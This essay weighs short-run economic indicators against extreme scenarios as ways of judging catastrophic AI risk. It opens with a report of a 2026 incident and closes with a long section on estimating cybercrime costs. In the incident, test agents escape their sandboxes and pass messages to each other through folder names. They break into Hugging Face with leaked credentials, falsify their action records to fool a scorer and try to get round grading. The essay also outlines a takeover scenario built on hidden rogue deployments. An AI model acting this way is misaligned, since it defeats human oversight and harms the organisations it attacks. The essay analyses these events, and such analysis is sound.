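# Short-run indicators and extreme scenarios as ways to assess catastrophic AI risk

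## The dispute after the Hugging Face break-in, and the terms it uses

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of a national economy or millions of lives. Human extinction is a separate case because nobody would be left to recover. No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can estimate the chance of one by counting past cases, as an insurer does with car accidents. People who assess the risk use indirect evidence, and they disagree about which evidence deserves weight. One camp, whose best-known member is the economist Tyler Cowen, wants quantities that anyone can check within a few years, such as the cost of cyberattacks, the price of insurance or the level of share prices. The other camp, which includes many AI safety researchers, works from detailed accounts of how things could go very wrong. Its members hold that the worst outcomes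 may outweigh all ordinary losses combined and could happen without any price moving first.

An incident in July 2026 sharpened this disagreement. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

### The break-in

An agent, in this sense, is an AI model that can run commands and pursue a task over many steps. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its agents could attack software. Each task supplies a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, without some of the safeguards in its public products so that it could see the models' full ability. Some of the tasks had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging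 Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

OpenAI had not intended the agents to communicate with each other. But they could install software from a shared internal store called Artifactory, and on 8 July some began writing messages in its folder names. Other agents found the messages and answered. Agents also reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others. The next day agents uploaded malicious datasets that made Hugging Face's servers first disclose internal data and then run the agents' commands. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, still not knowing which model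 was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face a day later and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began.

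The investigators found that the agents searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how an automated scorer worked. Newton (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, admits to having believed, like many others, that the agents wanted the answer key. The agents had worked out within hours how to generate the correct flag for any task, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have handed in their flags at the start.

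In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent tampered with the record by making it appear to run one command while it ran another. The cases the investigators noticed were small tests aimed at the automated scorer rather than at people, but the same trick alters the transcripts that human investigators read.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed that the investigation would not cover the extent of the security damage or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators had too much text to read in six days, so they gave much of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no deception in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any.

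The two companies are the main sources on the damage. OpenAI's technical report lists code run on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, full control of at least one production machine, stolen credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents also used four accounts at four publicly available services. Between 13 and 19 July, the agents returned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with public models or datasets, though the company was still checking for effects on customers' data when it published. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or on its products. Nobody reported an injury. Hugging Face rebuilt machines, replaced credentials and brought in forensic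 specialists, while OpenAI delayed some of its largest training runs. An economist could add up costs like these, which would be small compared with either company's value.

### Two readings of the same facts

Much of the early alarm was about control more than damage. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote a week after the disclosure that AI developers had long expected such an incident and that the best engineers still did not know how to prevent one. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus called the break-in a wake-up call and saw no guarantee that it would not happen again. OpenAI itself used the words "warning shot".

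Stronger statements followed, and Cowen collected several in a column for The Free Press. Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, excerpted the column around the start of September. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had written, "This might be the last warning we get." Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, had said that the incident felt like more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

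Cotra's line in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* measures distance from a stated starting point, but it has been widely quoted without its first half and is easy to misread as a probability. Six months earlier, a typical publicly known case of cheating involved one agent that edited a test so that it would pass. In July, over a thousand agents pursued shared projects that outlasted any single agent's run, and some gave up their own tasks to help the rest. Cotra judges that step to be larger than the one that remains. After one more like it, agents might try hard to keep a "rogue deployment" inside an AI company, meaning copies that run there without the company's knowledge or control. Cotra expects leading agents to be capable of this within six months. In Cotra's scenario, the hidden agents then draw in newer models, weaken the systems that might detect them, and gain control of the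 company's research as its staff hand over more of the work. By then, governments and armed forces may depend on the same AI systems. Cotra doubts that another warning will be as clear, because the July agents made little effort to hide from people and later ones might try to hide.

That is a forecast about capability followed by a chain of plausible steps, and Cotra gives no probability for the whole chain. The investigation supports the chain's starting point well but cannot support the later steps, because its scope excluded the agents' willingness to do more serious harm.

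Other people found the same incident reassuring, or at least no more worrying. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted in Willison (2026), thought that an openly downloadable model from 2025 could have managed such an escape with the right tools, and that the surprising part was how weak OpenAI's sandboxes were. He wrote this on 22 July, a month before the METR findings, and he was discussing escape and hacking, not the cooperation among hundreds of agents that mattered so much to Cotra.

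Cowen first responded in Marginal Revolution's *The optimal Bayesian update?* (2026). He saw a reason to worry more, because the event had come sooner and more dramatically than expected. He also saw two reasons to worry less. A Chinese AI model used in the defence seemed to have worked, and "absolutely no one was harmed" as far as anyone could tell. Cowen called the net effect indeterminate and complained that few people mentioned the reassuring points.

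Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that the Chinese model had played no part in the defence, since Hugging Face used it to study the logs afterwards, as the company's disclosure confirms. But Alexander overstates the intruders' success when he writes that they got everything they wanted and then left. Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, the company shut the agents out, and the later investigation found that they never obtained a general way past the scorer. Alexander also answered the other reassurance, the absence of harm, by arguing that a mild first case is little evidence about later ones. That argument depends on how a near miss should change one's beliefs.

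By August, Cowen was asking worried people for something more definite. In Marginal Revolution's *Act like it is science* (2026), he requests a way to estimate the extra cybersecurity costs, the resulting figure, and a list of the assets they had bet against.

### Four terms

Expected loss is each possible loss times its probability, added up over all the possible losses. For example, a house might have a 1 in 10 chance each year of a pipe leak that costs $500 to repair, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down, at a cost of $300,000. The leak contributes 0.1 × $500 = $50 a year and the fire 0.001 × $300,000 = $300, so the expected loss is $350 a year.

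Tail risk is the part of a risk that comes from outcomes far worse than the usual ones. For this house, it is the risk of a fire, which makes up six-sevenths of the expected loss even though about 99 in 100 owners will go ten years without one.

An extreme scenario is a description of how a very large loss could happen. For example, wiring overheats behind a wall at night, the smoke alarm has a flat battery, and the fire reaches the stairs before anyone wakes. The scenario has no probability attached, but it gives the owner a reason to check the battery. Cotra's path from a hidden deployment to control of an AI company is also an extreme scenario.

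A short-run indicator is a quantity that can be observed within months or a few years and compared with a forecast. A homeowner who predicts $50 a year in plumbing repairs can add up the receipts after a few years to see whether the guess was roughly right, but will learn almost nothing from them about the chance of a fire.

### Three questions in one quarrel

Cowen's request and Soares's warning sound like opposite answers to one question. They are closer to answers to different questions.

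Ordinary AI-related losses are the break-ins, frauds and repairs that happen every year and that firms can count, though with considerable effort. *Who Pays?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, notes that the costs of cyberattacks are hard to estimate, even though a single attack can cost a business millions of dollars. One estimate of how large these losses will be, which Cowen passed on in Marginal Revolution's *How much will cybersecurity costs rise?* (2026), is an extra $100 billion a year worldwide, a rise of about 20% in cyber costs.

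The size of ordinary losses from AI does not settle how likely a catastrophe is, because the two can have different causes. Someone can consistently accept the $100 billion figure for ordinary losses and still give a takeover a one in twenty chance, or expect ten times those losses and think a takeover impossible. Many small thefts by criminals who use AI would raise yearly losses without any agent escaping its operator's control. The July incident added little to those losses but was, on Cotra's reading, a long step towards something far worse. Evidence about ordinary losses therefore bears on catastrophe only if someone gives a reason why the two should rise together. Cowen predicts in his column that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI will very likely stay well below the harm of Covid or global warming. A reader who fears a takeover could accept this prediction, because it covers only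 cybersecurity.

The camps agree more than their tone suggests about what to do while the answers remain uncertain. Cowen wants a national and international effort to limit such episodes, and expects it to be expensive. Marcus wants AI development to slow down or pause until security improves. They differ most sharply over liability. Marcus thinks that only clear legal responsibility for harm would make the companies slow down. Cowen would exempt a company from standard liability if it had taken reasonable care and passed an audit by a private non-profit body that includes the major laboratories. Someone with a high or a low estimate of the risk of catastrophe could take either side, because the disagreement depends on how companies respond to lawsuits and audits, and on what the precautions cost.

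The proposed indicators differ in the same way, and each fits a narrower question than its users often have in mind.

| Indicator | Question that one can answer with it directly |
|---|---|
| Security costs | How much do organisations spend on preventing and repairing attacks, and is that growing faster than the economy? |
| Insurance premiums | What do insurers charge to cover the losses that their policies include? |
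| Share prices | What are investors willing to pay now for companies' future profits? |
| Interest rates | On what terms will people trade money now for money later? |
| Incident counts | How often does somebody notice and report that an AI system has acted outside its limits? |

None of the five directly measures the probability of a catastrophe. Using one to estimate that probability requires a further assumption, which can be shaky even for simpler questions. Marginal Revolution's *Numbers, numbers, numbers* (2026), for instance, takes a projection that spending on cyber insurance will almost double by 2030 as a very rough sign that cyber costs will double too, but spending on insurance can also grow because more firms buy it.

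Incident counts have a similar weakness because they depend on what companies disclose. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI officials told it of more than 80 occasions on which the company lost control of its agents during testing, and that OpenAI then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI answered that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab" (*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, The Straits Times, 2026). If so, a count from one company is only part of the total, and a rise in the count next year could mean more escapes or just more disclosure.

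## The argument for short-run numbers

Cowen accepts that figures like the insurance projection are rough. He wrote on Marginal Revolution that they might not be the right numbers but were "better than no numbers at all", and that he would ideally like numbers tied to market data. He made this request several times between August and September 2026, changing the details.

### What Cowen asked for

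In his August request, Cowen looked two or three years ahead, when someone could calculate how much AI break-ins had added to the cost of cybersecurity. Worried people could give separate estimates for different regulatory scenarios, and anyone could later compare these with what happened. The bets he asked about were short sales, in which an investor borrows an asset and sells it, hoping to buy it back at a lower price. On Marginal Revolution, he listed no short sales of his own. He expects costs, but thinks society can still "muddle through" and shares can still rise.

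People did produce estimates. On Marginal Revolution, Cowen called one partial estimate realistic but "rather modest relative to the Angst". Besides the separate figure of $100 billion a year already mentioned, he shared figures that Brad Carson, a former US congressman, had produced with AI agents, and others from superforecasters, people whose predictions have been unusually accurate. He also asked for figures as a share of GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year, and proposed that every public expression of despair about AI include such a figure in a footnote.

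In his Free Press column, excerpted on Marginal Revolution, Cowen shortened the horizon to the next year or two. He also asked separately for the cost of the basic safeguards that everyone agrees are essential and for the damage that would remain despite them. This improves on the August request, because a country that spends heavily on defence may suffer few losses, and counting only losses would understate its problem.

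Cowen takes AI's capabilities seriously. In April, Harvard Gazette (2026) reported his view that the older security software many companies use would not withstand coming models. According to a discussion published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he also signed a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, bringing great wealth and large-scale job losses. He disagrees with people who fear an AI catastrophe about whether powerful AI would lead to one.

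### The premises

Cowen has not set his argument out formally, but it seems to need four premises:

- A concern that is meant to guide policy should yield predictions that other people can check.
- Forecasts of near-term costs, such as the added cost of cyberattacks, are predictions of this kind.
- A grave danger from AI would raise those costs, or move market prices, well before it did its worst.
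- People who believed in the danger would trade on their belief.

If all four hold, then low cost forecasts and unchanged portfolios are reasons to doubt the danger.

The premises about checkable predictions and near-term costs concern method, so they could be good advice whether AI turns out to be dangerous or harmless. Cowen gave his reason for favouring the short run in a March 2023 post, which Scott Alexander quoted at length in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. Cowen wrote that nobody is good at predicting what a radical new technology will do in the medium or long term, though people can predict the short term imperfectly. He also distrusted long chains of reasoning about the future, because destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society adapts, and people who reason from a blank slate therefore become gloomier the longer they go on. Regularly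 scoring predictions against real events would be a sensible check on that tendency.

But this view also limits what the forecasts can show. If nobody can foresee the state of the world ten years after a new technology arrives, an accurate forecast of cyber costs in 2028 is little evidence that the forecaster can predict longer-run effects.

The premises about warning signs and trading could be false even if the advice on method is sound. Whether costs would rise in advance depends on how a catastrophe would unfold. In Cotra's scenario, agents hide inside an AI company and avoid attention, which might leave the cost of cyberattacks unchanged until late. Yglesias (2026) reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that the investment advice he has received from people worried about AI safety was mostly to buy, for instance shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. They expect AI to become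 enormously powerful, and for an investor that expectation matters more than the chance of extinction. If Yglesias is right, someone can be sincerely worried about the danger without having shorted anything.

Cowen moves rather quickly from how to assess the risk to conclusions about the risk itself. In August he called an accurate cost forecast a "simple way to prove yourself largely correct". Such a forecast would prove someone correct about costs, but it would be evidence about catastrophe only if the danger shows up in costs. He had asked for numbers in the name of science, and when estimates arrived, he made the same move by treating a modest one as a reason for less anxiety.

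### From missing models to missing costs

*My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) links to an interview in which Cowen argued that people worried about AI risk needed to make a more convincing case. Around that time, he said he had asked well-informed people for a mathematical model of how the world was supposed to end, and that nobody had built one in some twenty years of serious discussion. He contrasted this with Covid and climate change, where researchers had built models, shown their assumptions and tested the results against data.

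Readers in AI safety replied with a list of models. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report estimates when developers could afford to train an AI that transforms the economy, using the human brain and biological evolution as guides to how much computation the training would take. Tom Davidson's 2023 model estimates how quickly AI would go from being able to do a fifth of cognitive work to all of it. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* divides the path to catastrophe into six steps, gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the probabilities.

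So Cowen was wrong to say that no model existed, though he could reasonably have found these incomplete. Cotra and Davidson model the growth of AI's abilities but not the harm that could follow. Carlsmith includes the harm, but his probabilities are considered judgements. An economist would probably call the result a structured opinion, because economists usually want a model in which people or firms respond to incentives and the outcome follows from their choices.

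In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that compete to build a powerful AI first and can gain speed by neglecting safety. They found that extra teams can increase the danger, and so can better information about rivals' progress. But they assumed that less caution makes a disaster more likely, which is the point a sceptic wants demonstrated.

Probably no model could fully meet Cowen's request. Physicists understand nuclear warheads very well, but nobody has an equation that predicts whether a government will use them, so analysts rely on war games and expert judgement. Even the Covid models were much better at describing how an infection spreads than at predicting how the public would respond to it.

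In a November 2023 Bloomberg column, republished by Advisor Perspectives, Cowen wrote that the pessimists lacked the large body of peer-reviewed research that supports arguments about climate change, and that in another context people might call this "pseudo-science". He added that risk premiums, the extra return that investors demand for holding risky assets, were not especially high. He argued that someone who expected AI to end the world could probably profit during "some intermediate period" by betting on a falling market, but said that the pessimists he asked had almost never adjusted their portfolios.

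His later request for estimates of cyber costs is much easier to meet, because any informed person can guess next year's security bills, while few people can model the end of the world. But those bills are also further removed from what the pessimists fear.

### The historical comparisons

Cowen also argues from history in his Free Press column. He writes that Americans have drastically overreacted to real problems many times, each time after "one emotionally vivid incident". His examples are the pesticide DDT, the Y2K computer bug, global warming, Covid, the birth defects caused by thalidomide, and nuclear power. If alarm is usually excessive, the alarm about Hugging Face probably is too.

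Cowen's best example is nuclear power. Researchers have detected no deaths from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, but Cowen argues in another column that it contributed significantly to the mothballing of the American industry. Meanwhile, air pollution from coal plants killed a great many people. But fear was only part of the cause of nuclear power's decline. The newsletter Faster, Please! attributes the decline as much to economics as to lost public support, and American utilities were already cancelling reactor orders in the mid-1970s.

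DDT is harder to judge. The United States banned most uses in 1972, partly because the chemical thinned the eggshells of eagles and other birds, many of which have since recovered. Critics say the wider campaign against DDT led to deaths by discouraging its use against malaria. But the American ban exempted public health uses, and mosquitoes were becoming resistant anyway.

Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies before its maker withdrew it in Germany in 1961. The stricter American drug law that followed delayed useful medicines, so legislators arguably overreacted. But few of the babies were American, because Frances Kelsey at the Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve the drug without more evidence. She did so before anyone had established that it caused birth defects or measured the harm.

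Covid killed millions of people. Many governments did too little at the start, and some later kept schools closed for too long. Alexander recalls doctors who dismissed the possibility that the virus spread between humans because nobody had yet studied it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* (2023), remembers the German health minister moving within about two days in March 2020 from saying that Covid was nothing to worry about to saying that it was inevitable, both of which implied that there was nothing to do. Much of the damage from global warming and much of the spending on it are still to come, so it is too early for a final judgment on whether people overreacted.

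Covid and climate change are also awkward examples for Cowen because he cited them in 2023 as fields with proper models and in 2026 as cases of overreaction. The two views are consistent, but if both are right, good models did not prevent the overreaction, and it is not obvious why a GDP figure in a footnote would do more to prevent overreaction to AI.

His list also leaves out the dangers that people took too lightly, such as asbestos, leaded petrol and the mortgage lending that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. He has shown that overreaction happens, but to show that it is the usual response he would also need to count the cases of complacency.

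### What happened with Y2K

Y2K was a computer problem with a known deadline and a large repair bill. Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. A program that calculated the age of someone born in 1960 might subtract 60 from 00 and get minus 60.

The US Commerce Department estimated in November 1999 that the country would spend about $100 billion on the Y2K problem between 1995 and 2001. The consultancy Gartner put the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion. US GDP was then a little under $10 trillion, so the US estimate was about 1% of one year's output, or less than 0.2% a year over the period.

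Some systems failed despite the repairs. About 10,000 card terminals in British shops stopped working in the last days of December 1999. A Pentagon computer that processed spy-satellite images went down for a few hours and took several days to restore fully. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong assessments of the risk of Down's syndrome. But power grids stayed up and aircraft flew normally, and many people concluded that it had been a false alarm.

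That conclusion does not follow from the small losses alone. The benefit of the repairs is the damage that would have happened without them minus the damage that happened anyway, and people saw only the second amount. Suppose someone thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance that the bug was serious, meaning that it would have done grave damage if everyone had ignored it. Suppose also that heavy spending had a 90% chance of keeping losses small if the bug was serious, and that losses had a 99% chance of staying small if it was minor. These figures are only for illustration. After the quiet New Year, the probability that the bug was serious becomes:

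(0.5 × 0.90) ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.48

The person should move from 50% to 48%, which is hardly any change.

Places that made few repairs provide better evidence. The economist John Quiggin, among others, pointed out that some countries and many small organisations had done little and had suffered few problems. If such places had only a 20% chance of escaping a serious bug unharmed, the same calculation lowers the probability that the bug was serious from 50% to about 17%. The comparison is imperfect, though, because some of these places depended less on computers, and many used software that its makers had already corrected for customers elsewhere. If those advantages raised their chance of escaping to 60%, the probability falls only to about 38%.

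Cowen may well be right that people overreacted to Y2K, but he needs evidence of this second kind to show it. He also needs to separate exaggerated fear from wasteful spending, because the bug could have been dangerous in banks and power stations even if many firms wasted money on minor systems that they could have fixed after a failure.

A share-of-GDP figure would not have shown how dangerous the bug was. Someone in 1995 who predicted the $100 billion exactly would have passed a test like Cowen's without knowing the danger. The same could happen with AI. If companies spend heavily on containing their agents and the next two years are quiet, people will disagree about whether the spending worked or was never needed.

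### Who has to supply the numbers

Several people accused Cowen of making an "isolated demand for rigor", which means applying a strict standard only to claims one dislikes. In *AI #181*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz said Cowen had set a new record for it. Cowen's Bloomberg column gives the charge some support. He wrote there that AI would probably lower humanity's total risk of extinction, admitted that nobody has a scientific way of measuring this, and sided with "more intelligence and science" anyway. That judgement may be reasonable, but it is no more based on a model than the pessimists' judgement is.

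Cowen replied that he should not have to demand anything, and that people who are very worried about AI should be eager to provide the rigor "whether or not it is provided elsewhere". This is a fair answer to the complaint about double standards, because anyone who wants to persuade doubters has a reason to offer the kind of evidence they respect, even if they are inconsistent.

It does not answer Mowshowitz's other objection, that the numbers have little to do with the danger. He imagines meeting the request perfectly by correctly forecasting a 200% rise in cybersecurity costs and gaining 500% on his short positions. He thinks almost nobody, including Cowen, would then take extinction more seriously, and he notes that Cowen has never said which result would change his mind.

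The objection is strong, and Cowen's own treatment of the insurance projection supports it. Growth from $15 billion to $28 billion over five years is about 13% a year. Cowen remarks that one person could expect cyber costs to rise at that rate until defences catch up, while another could expect them to keep rising until the whole economy collapses. Unless both say in advance what they expect to see by a certain date, they can agree on the figure and learn nothing about who is right.

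Mowshowitz grants that cost forecasts are useful in practice and help people build a track record. Aschenbrenner had already appealed to track records in 2023. Cowen had said a year earlier that forecasts of human-level AI made his head hurt. By contrast, many of the people who had correctly expected rapid progress were building the systems and were worried about controlling them, and some had bought Nvidia shares early. Their success is a reason to listen to them about how fast AI will improve, but it is weaker evidence about whether humans will keep control, because nobody has yet been able to score predictions about that.

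Alexander's 2023 reply on Astral Codex Ten was about the burden of proof. He accused Cowen of reasoning that AI will be fine because nobody can predict what it will do. He argued that no neutral starting point favours safety. No major invention has killed everyone, but on Alexander's telling, each time a more intelligent human species appeared, it wiped out its predecessor. Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% and complained that Cowen would only call it a "distant possibility".

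Alexander is right that ignorance is no reason for confidence, but his own rule of assigning a 50% probability under total uncertainty is not neutral either, because the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. "AI kills everyone" and "AI does not kill everyone" get 50% each, but if the second is split into nine different futures and all ten count equally, extinction gets 10%. Alexander makes the same criticism of people who make a danger seem unlikely by listing many harmless alternatives.

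It seems more sensible for the burden of proof to depend on what someone is asking others to do. In 2023 Cowen objected to calls to stop a major technology on the basis of little confirmed research. Stopping would mean a large loss if the danger turned out to be small, so it needs a strong case. Better sandboxes cost far less and would also help against ordinary hackers. Cowen supported an expensive international effort to contain rogue models in the same column where he was still asking for estimates. In August he told worried people that they could send him their numbers without giving up the safety measures they preferred.

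## Cyber losses and security spending as a share of GDP

Anyone who sends Cowen an estimate of cyber costs must first decide what to count. When a thief empties a company's bank account, the amount stolen is easy to measure, but the company may also stop work for a week, hire lawyers, replace its computers and lose customers. Researchers include different items from this list, which is partly why their estimates of the worldwide total range from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions.

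### The parts of the cost

In 2011 the security firm Detica estimated, in a report for the British government, that cybercrime cost the country £27 billion a year, about 1.8% of GDP. Companies supposedly bore £21 billion of this, mostly through espionage and stolen business secrets. Few experts believed it, and the chief scientist at the Ministry of Defence asked a group of academics to work out what anyone actually knew. Anderson, Barton and colleagues, in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, answered him in 2012. They divided the cost to society into three parts:

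- Direct losses fall on the victim of a particular crime. They include stolen money and the time it takes to repair the damage.
- Indirect losses fall on society because the crime exists at all. For example, some people avoid online banking, so banks have to keep more branches open.
- Defence costs pay for prevention, such as antivirus software, staff training and police work.

Business interruption, the income that a firm loses while its systems are down, is not classified consistently. It fits the academics' definition of a direct loss, because a particular victim suffers it. But *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) classes it as indirect and leaves it out of its total, because indirect costs are so hard to measure. The omission could matter a great deal. Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, paid hackers a ransom of $4.4 million in 2021, according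 to CSIS, but it also shut its pipeline for several days. Coalition, a cyber insurer, says that good data on interruption are lacking.

Cyber losses and security spending also overlap. CSIS's August 2026 analysis lists the costs of a data breach at Equifax, a consumer credit company: $221.5 million in the short term, $575 million to $700 million in legal settlements, and at least $1 billion for court-ordered security improvements. More than half of the total was for preventing future breaches. A researcher who adds victims' costs to security firms' revenue could count that $1 billion twice.

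Anderson and colleagues found that cybercriminals take much less than everyone else spends because of them. In 2010 the owners of one botnet, a network of hijacked computers, sent a third of the world's spam and earned about $2.7 million from it. Spam prevention probably cost the world over $1 billion.

*Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) repeated the study and found the same overall picture. Tax and welfare fraud, which has largely moved online, cost a typical citizen a few hundred dollars a year. Payment fraud cost tens of dollars and purely computer crimes only tens of cents, while defending against the infrastructure behind these two cost tens of dollars more. A total that includes every fraud committed through a website will therefore be far larger than one that covers only hacking. In the 2012 figures, tax fraud came to $125 billion worldwide and online card fraud to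 $4.2 billion. The researchers refused to add up their table because they expected people to quote the sum without its caveats.

Their 2019 study also supports Cowen's preference for shares over raw amounts. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value since 2012, but payments had grown even faster, so criminals were taking a slightly smaller share of each dollar spent.

### Why the totals differ so much

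Lukosiute and colleagues at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, reviewed 27 estimates of cybercrime costs and then made their own. Their calculation shows how much a global total depends on a few guesses.

For businesses, they started from a British government survey. In the previous year 43% of firms had noticed a breach or attack, 16% of those had suffered a bad outcome such as stolen money or lost files, and the worst incident had cost each of these firms £8,260 on average. Multiplying the three numbers gives about £570, or $726, for every firm in the country. The researchers then scaled this up:

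$726 × 3 × 1.43 million × 1.8 × 32 ≈ $180 billion

There are 1.43 million British firms with employees, the factor of 1.8 adds the public sector, and world GDP is about 32 times British GDP. The factor of 3 is a guess, needed because the survey covered only the cost of each firm's worst incident. The researchers assumed that all of a firm's incidents together cost three times as much. If the worst incident were the whole cost, the estimate would be $60 billion. Firms that noticed any attacks had about 20 a year on average, and if each cost as much as the worst one, the estimate would be $1.2 trillion. The researchers sensibly think the true figure is nearer the low end, and they round their result to $200 billion.

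For individuals, the researchers used a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults, who had lost an average of $49 a year to six kinds of online crime. To allow for other kinds, they used these six kinds' share of total losses, which they give as 30% in one place and 14% in another. Adjusted for inflation and scaled to the world, losses come to a little over $200 billion using 30% and about $440 billion using 14%. The researchers settled on $200 billion.

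They also added $100 billion for defence, half of what the world spends on security products and services. They assumed the other half goes to responding to attacks, a cost the business survey already covers. The total is about $500 billion a year, and they are 90% confident that the true figure lies between $100 billion and $1 trillion.

The totals in the trillions come from weaker methods, or from studies that people have misread. In 2018 the research organisation RAND published three models, with results of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. According to Lukosiute and colleagues, the first two estimate how much attackers could destroy without considering how likely they are to try. The second also treats every asset as exposed, including cornfields. The third takes about 900 incidents serious enough to enter a commercial database and assumes that every firm in a victim's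 industry loses a similar share of its revenue. RAND did not set out to measure actual yearly losses, so the misreading is mostly the fault of people who quote its results as if it had.

The best-known figure for the cost of cybercrime is the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures' estimate of $10.5 trillion for 2025, or 9% of world GDP, according to Cybercrime Magazine's *Seizing AI's Trillion Dollar Cyber Opportunity* (2025). In *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader traced an earlier version of the figure, $8 trillion for 2023, to a report that gave no source for it. The report put ransomware at $20 billion and cryptocurrency crime at $30 billion, together less than 1% of the total. The reader took the report for a marketing tool because downloading it required a business email address.

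The reader also pointed out that $8 trillion is $1,000 for every person on Earth, and called this implausible. That seems right. Lukosiute and colleagues' $500 billion comes to about $60 per person, and the top of their range is only about $120. Another reader thought an estimate could reach a few trillion dollars if it included everything people would do differently in a world without cybercrime, but that such a number wouldn't help anyone decide how much to spend on security.

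A source that gives a high total for cybercrime costs may still forecast slow growth. Cybercrime Magazine has since suggested that costs could grow by 2.5% a year from 2026 and level off at around $12.2 trillion by 2031. At that rate, cybercrime costs would probably shrink as a share of GDP.

### Cowen's figures as shares of GDP

Cowen wrote on Marginal Revolution that he did not disagree with Brad Carson's estimate, but he wanted exact numbers as a share of GDP so that "everybody can calm down just a wee bit". The table converts the figures he cited, and two of the world totals, to shares of GDP. World GDP was about $117 trillion in 2025, and US GDP was about $31 trillion. For later years, the table assumes that both grow by 5% a year, including inflation.

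| Figure | Amount | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber insurance premiums worldwide, 2025 | $15 billion | 0.013% |
| Cyber insurance premiums worldwide, 2030 forecast | $28 billion | 0.019% |
| Extra cyber costs worldwide, per year | $100 billion | 0.09% |
| All cybercrime costs worldwide, Lukosiute and colleagues | $500 billion | 0.4% |
| All cybercrime costs worldwide, Cybersecurity Ventures | $10.5 trillion | 9% |
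| US cybersecurity costs now | $100 billion to $300 billion | 0.3% to 1.0% of US GDP |
| US cybersecurity costs in 2031, if they double | $200 billion to $600 billion | 0.5% to 1.4% of US GDP |

The extra $100 billion is small as a share of world GDP. If the world economy grows by 3% a year after inflation, it adds that much output in less than two weeks. The United States spent about twice as large a share of its own GDP each year on the Y2K bug.

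Cowen described the $100 billion as a 20% increase, which implies that the world now loses $500 billion a year. Lukosiute and colleagues use the same two numbers, but in their report the 20% is how much AI would have to increase cybercrime to cause $100 billion of extra damage, not a forecast. They chose that amount because some AI companies have used a threshold of about that size to define catastrophic harm, whereas Cowen found it "rather modest". Both views are defensible, because the companies were mostly thinking of a single disaster, while Cowen's figure adds up a year of separate crimes across the world.

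Cyber losses that amount to a small share of world GDP can still ruin the people who bear them. A small company that cannot afford good security may go bankrupt after an attack that would barely affect a bank. CSIS expects the heaviest losses to fall on small firms and on firms outside the United States. One reason is that for two months Anthropic let only about 50 organisations use Mythos, an AI model that is very good at finding software flaws. It later expanded access to about 200, most of them large multinationals.

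Cowen got the US range of $100 billion to $300 billion from the AI model Claude. It fits the GovAI estimate fairly well, since the American share of $500 billion, in proportion to GDP, would be about $130 billion. But the range is so wide that if costs were really $100 billion now and doubled within five years, they would still be in the middle of it.

The insurance forecast that Cowen quoted on Marginal Revolution comes from Munich Re, which insures other insurers. It is a forecast of total premiums, which are only an indirect measure of losses. Total premiums equal the number of policies times their average price. If 10% more firms buy cover each year and the price rises by 3%, the market grows by about 13% a year (1.10 × 1.03 ≈ 1.13). That matches Munich Re's forecast, even if the average firm suffers no more attacks than before. The price can also change without any change in losses,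 because a premium includes the insurer's expenses and a charge for uncertainty.

Losses can also grow faster than premiums. Premiums of $15 billion are about 3% of the estimated $500 billion in losses, so uninsured victims could lose far more than before without much effect on the insurance market.

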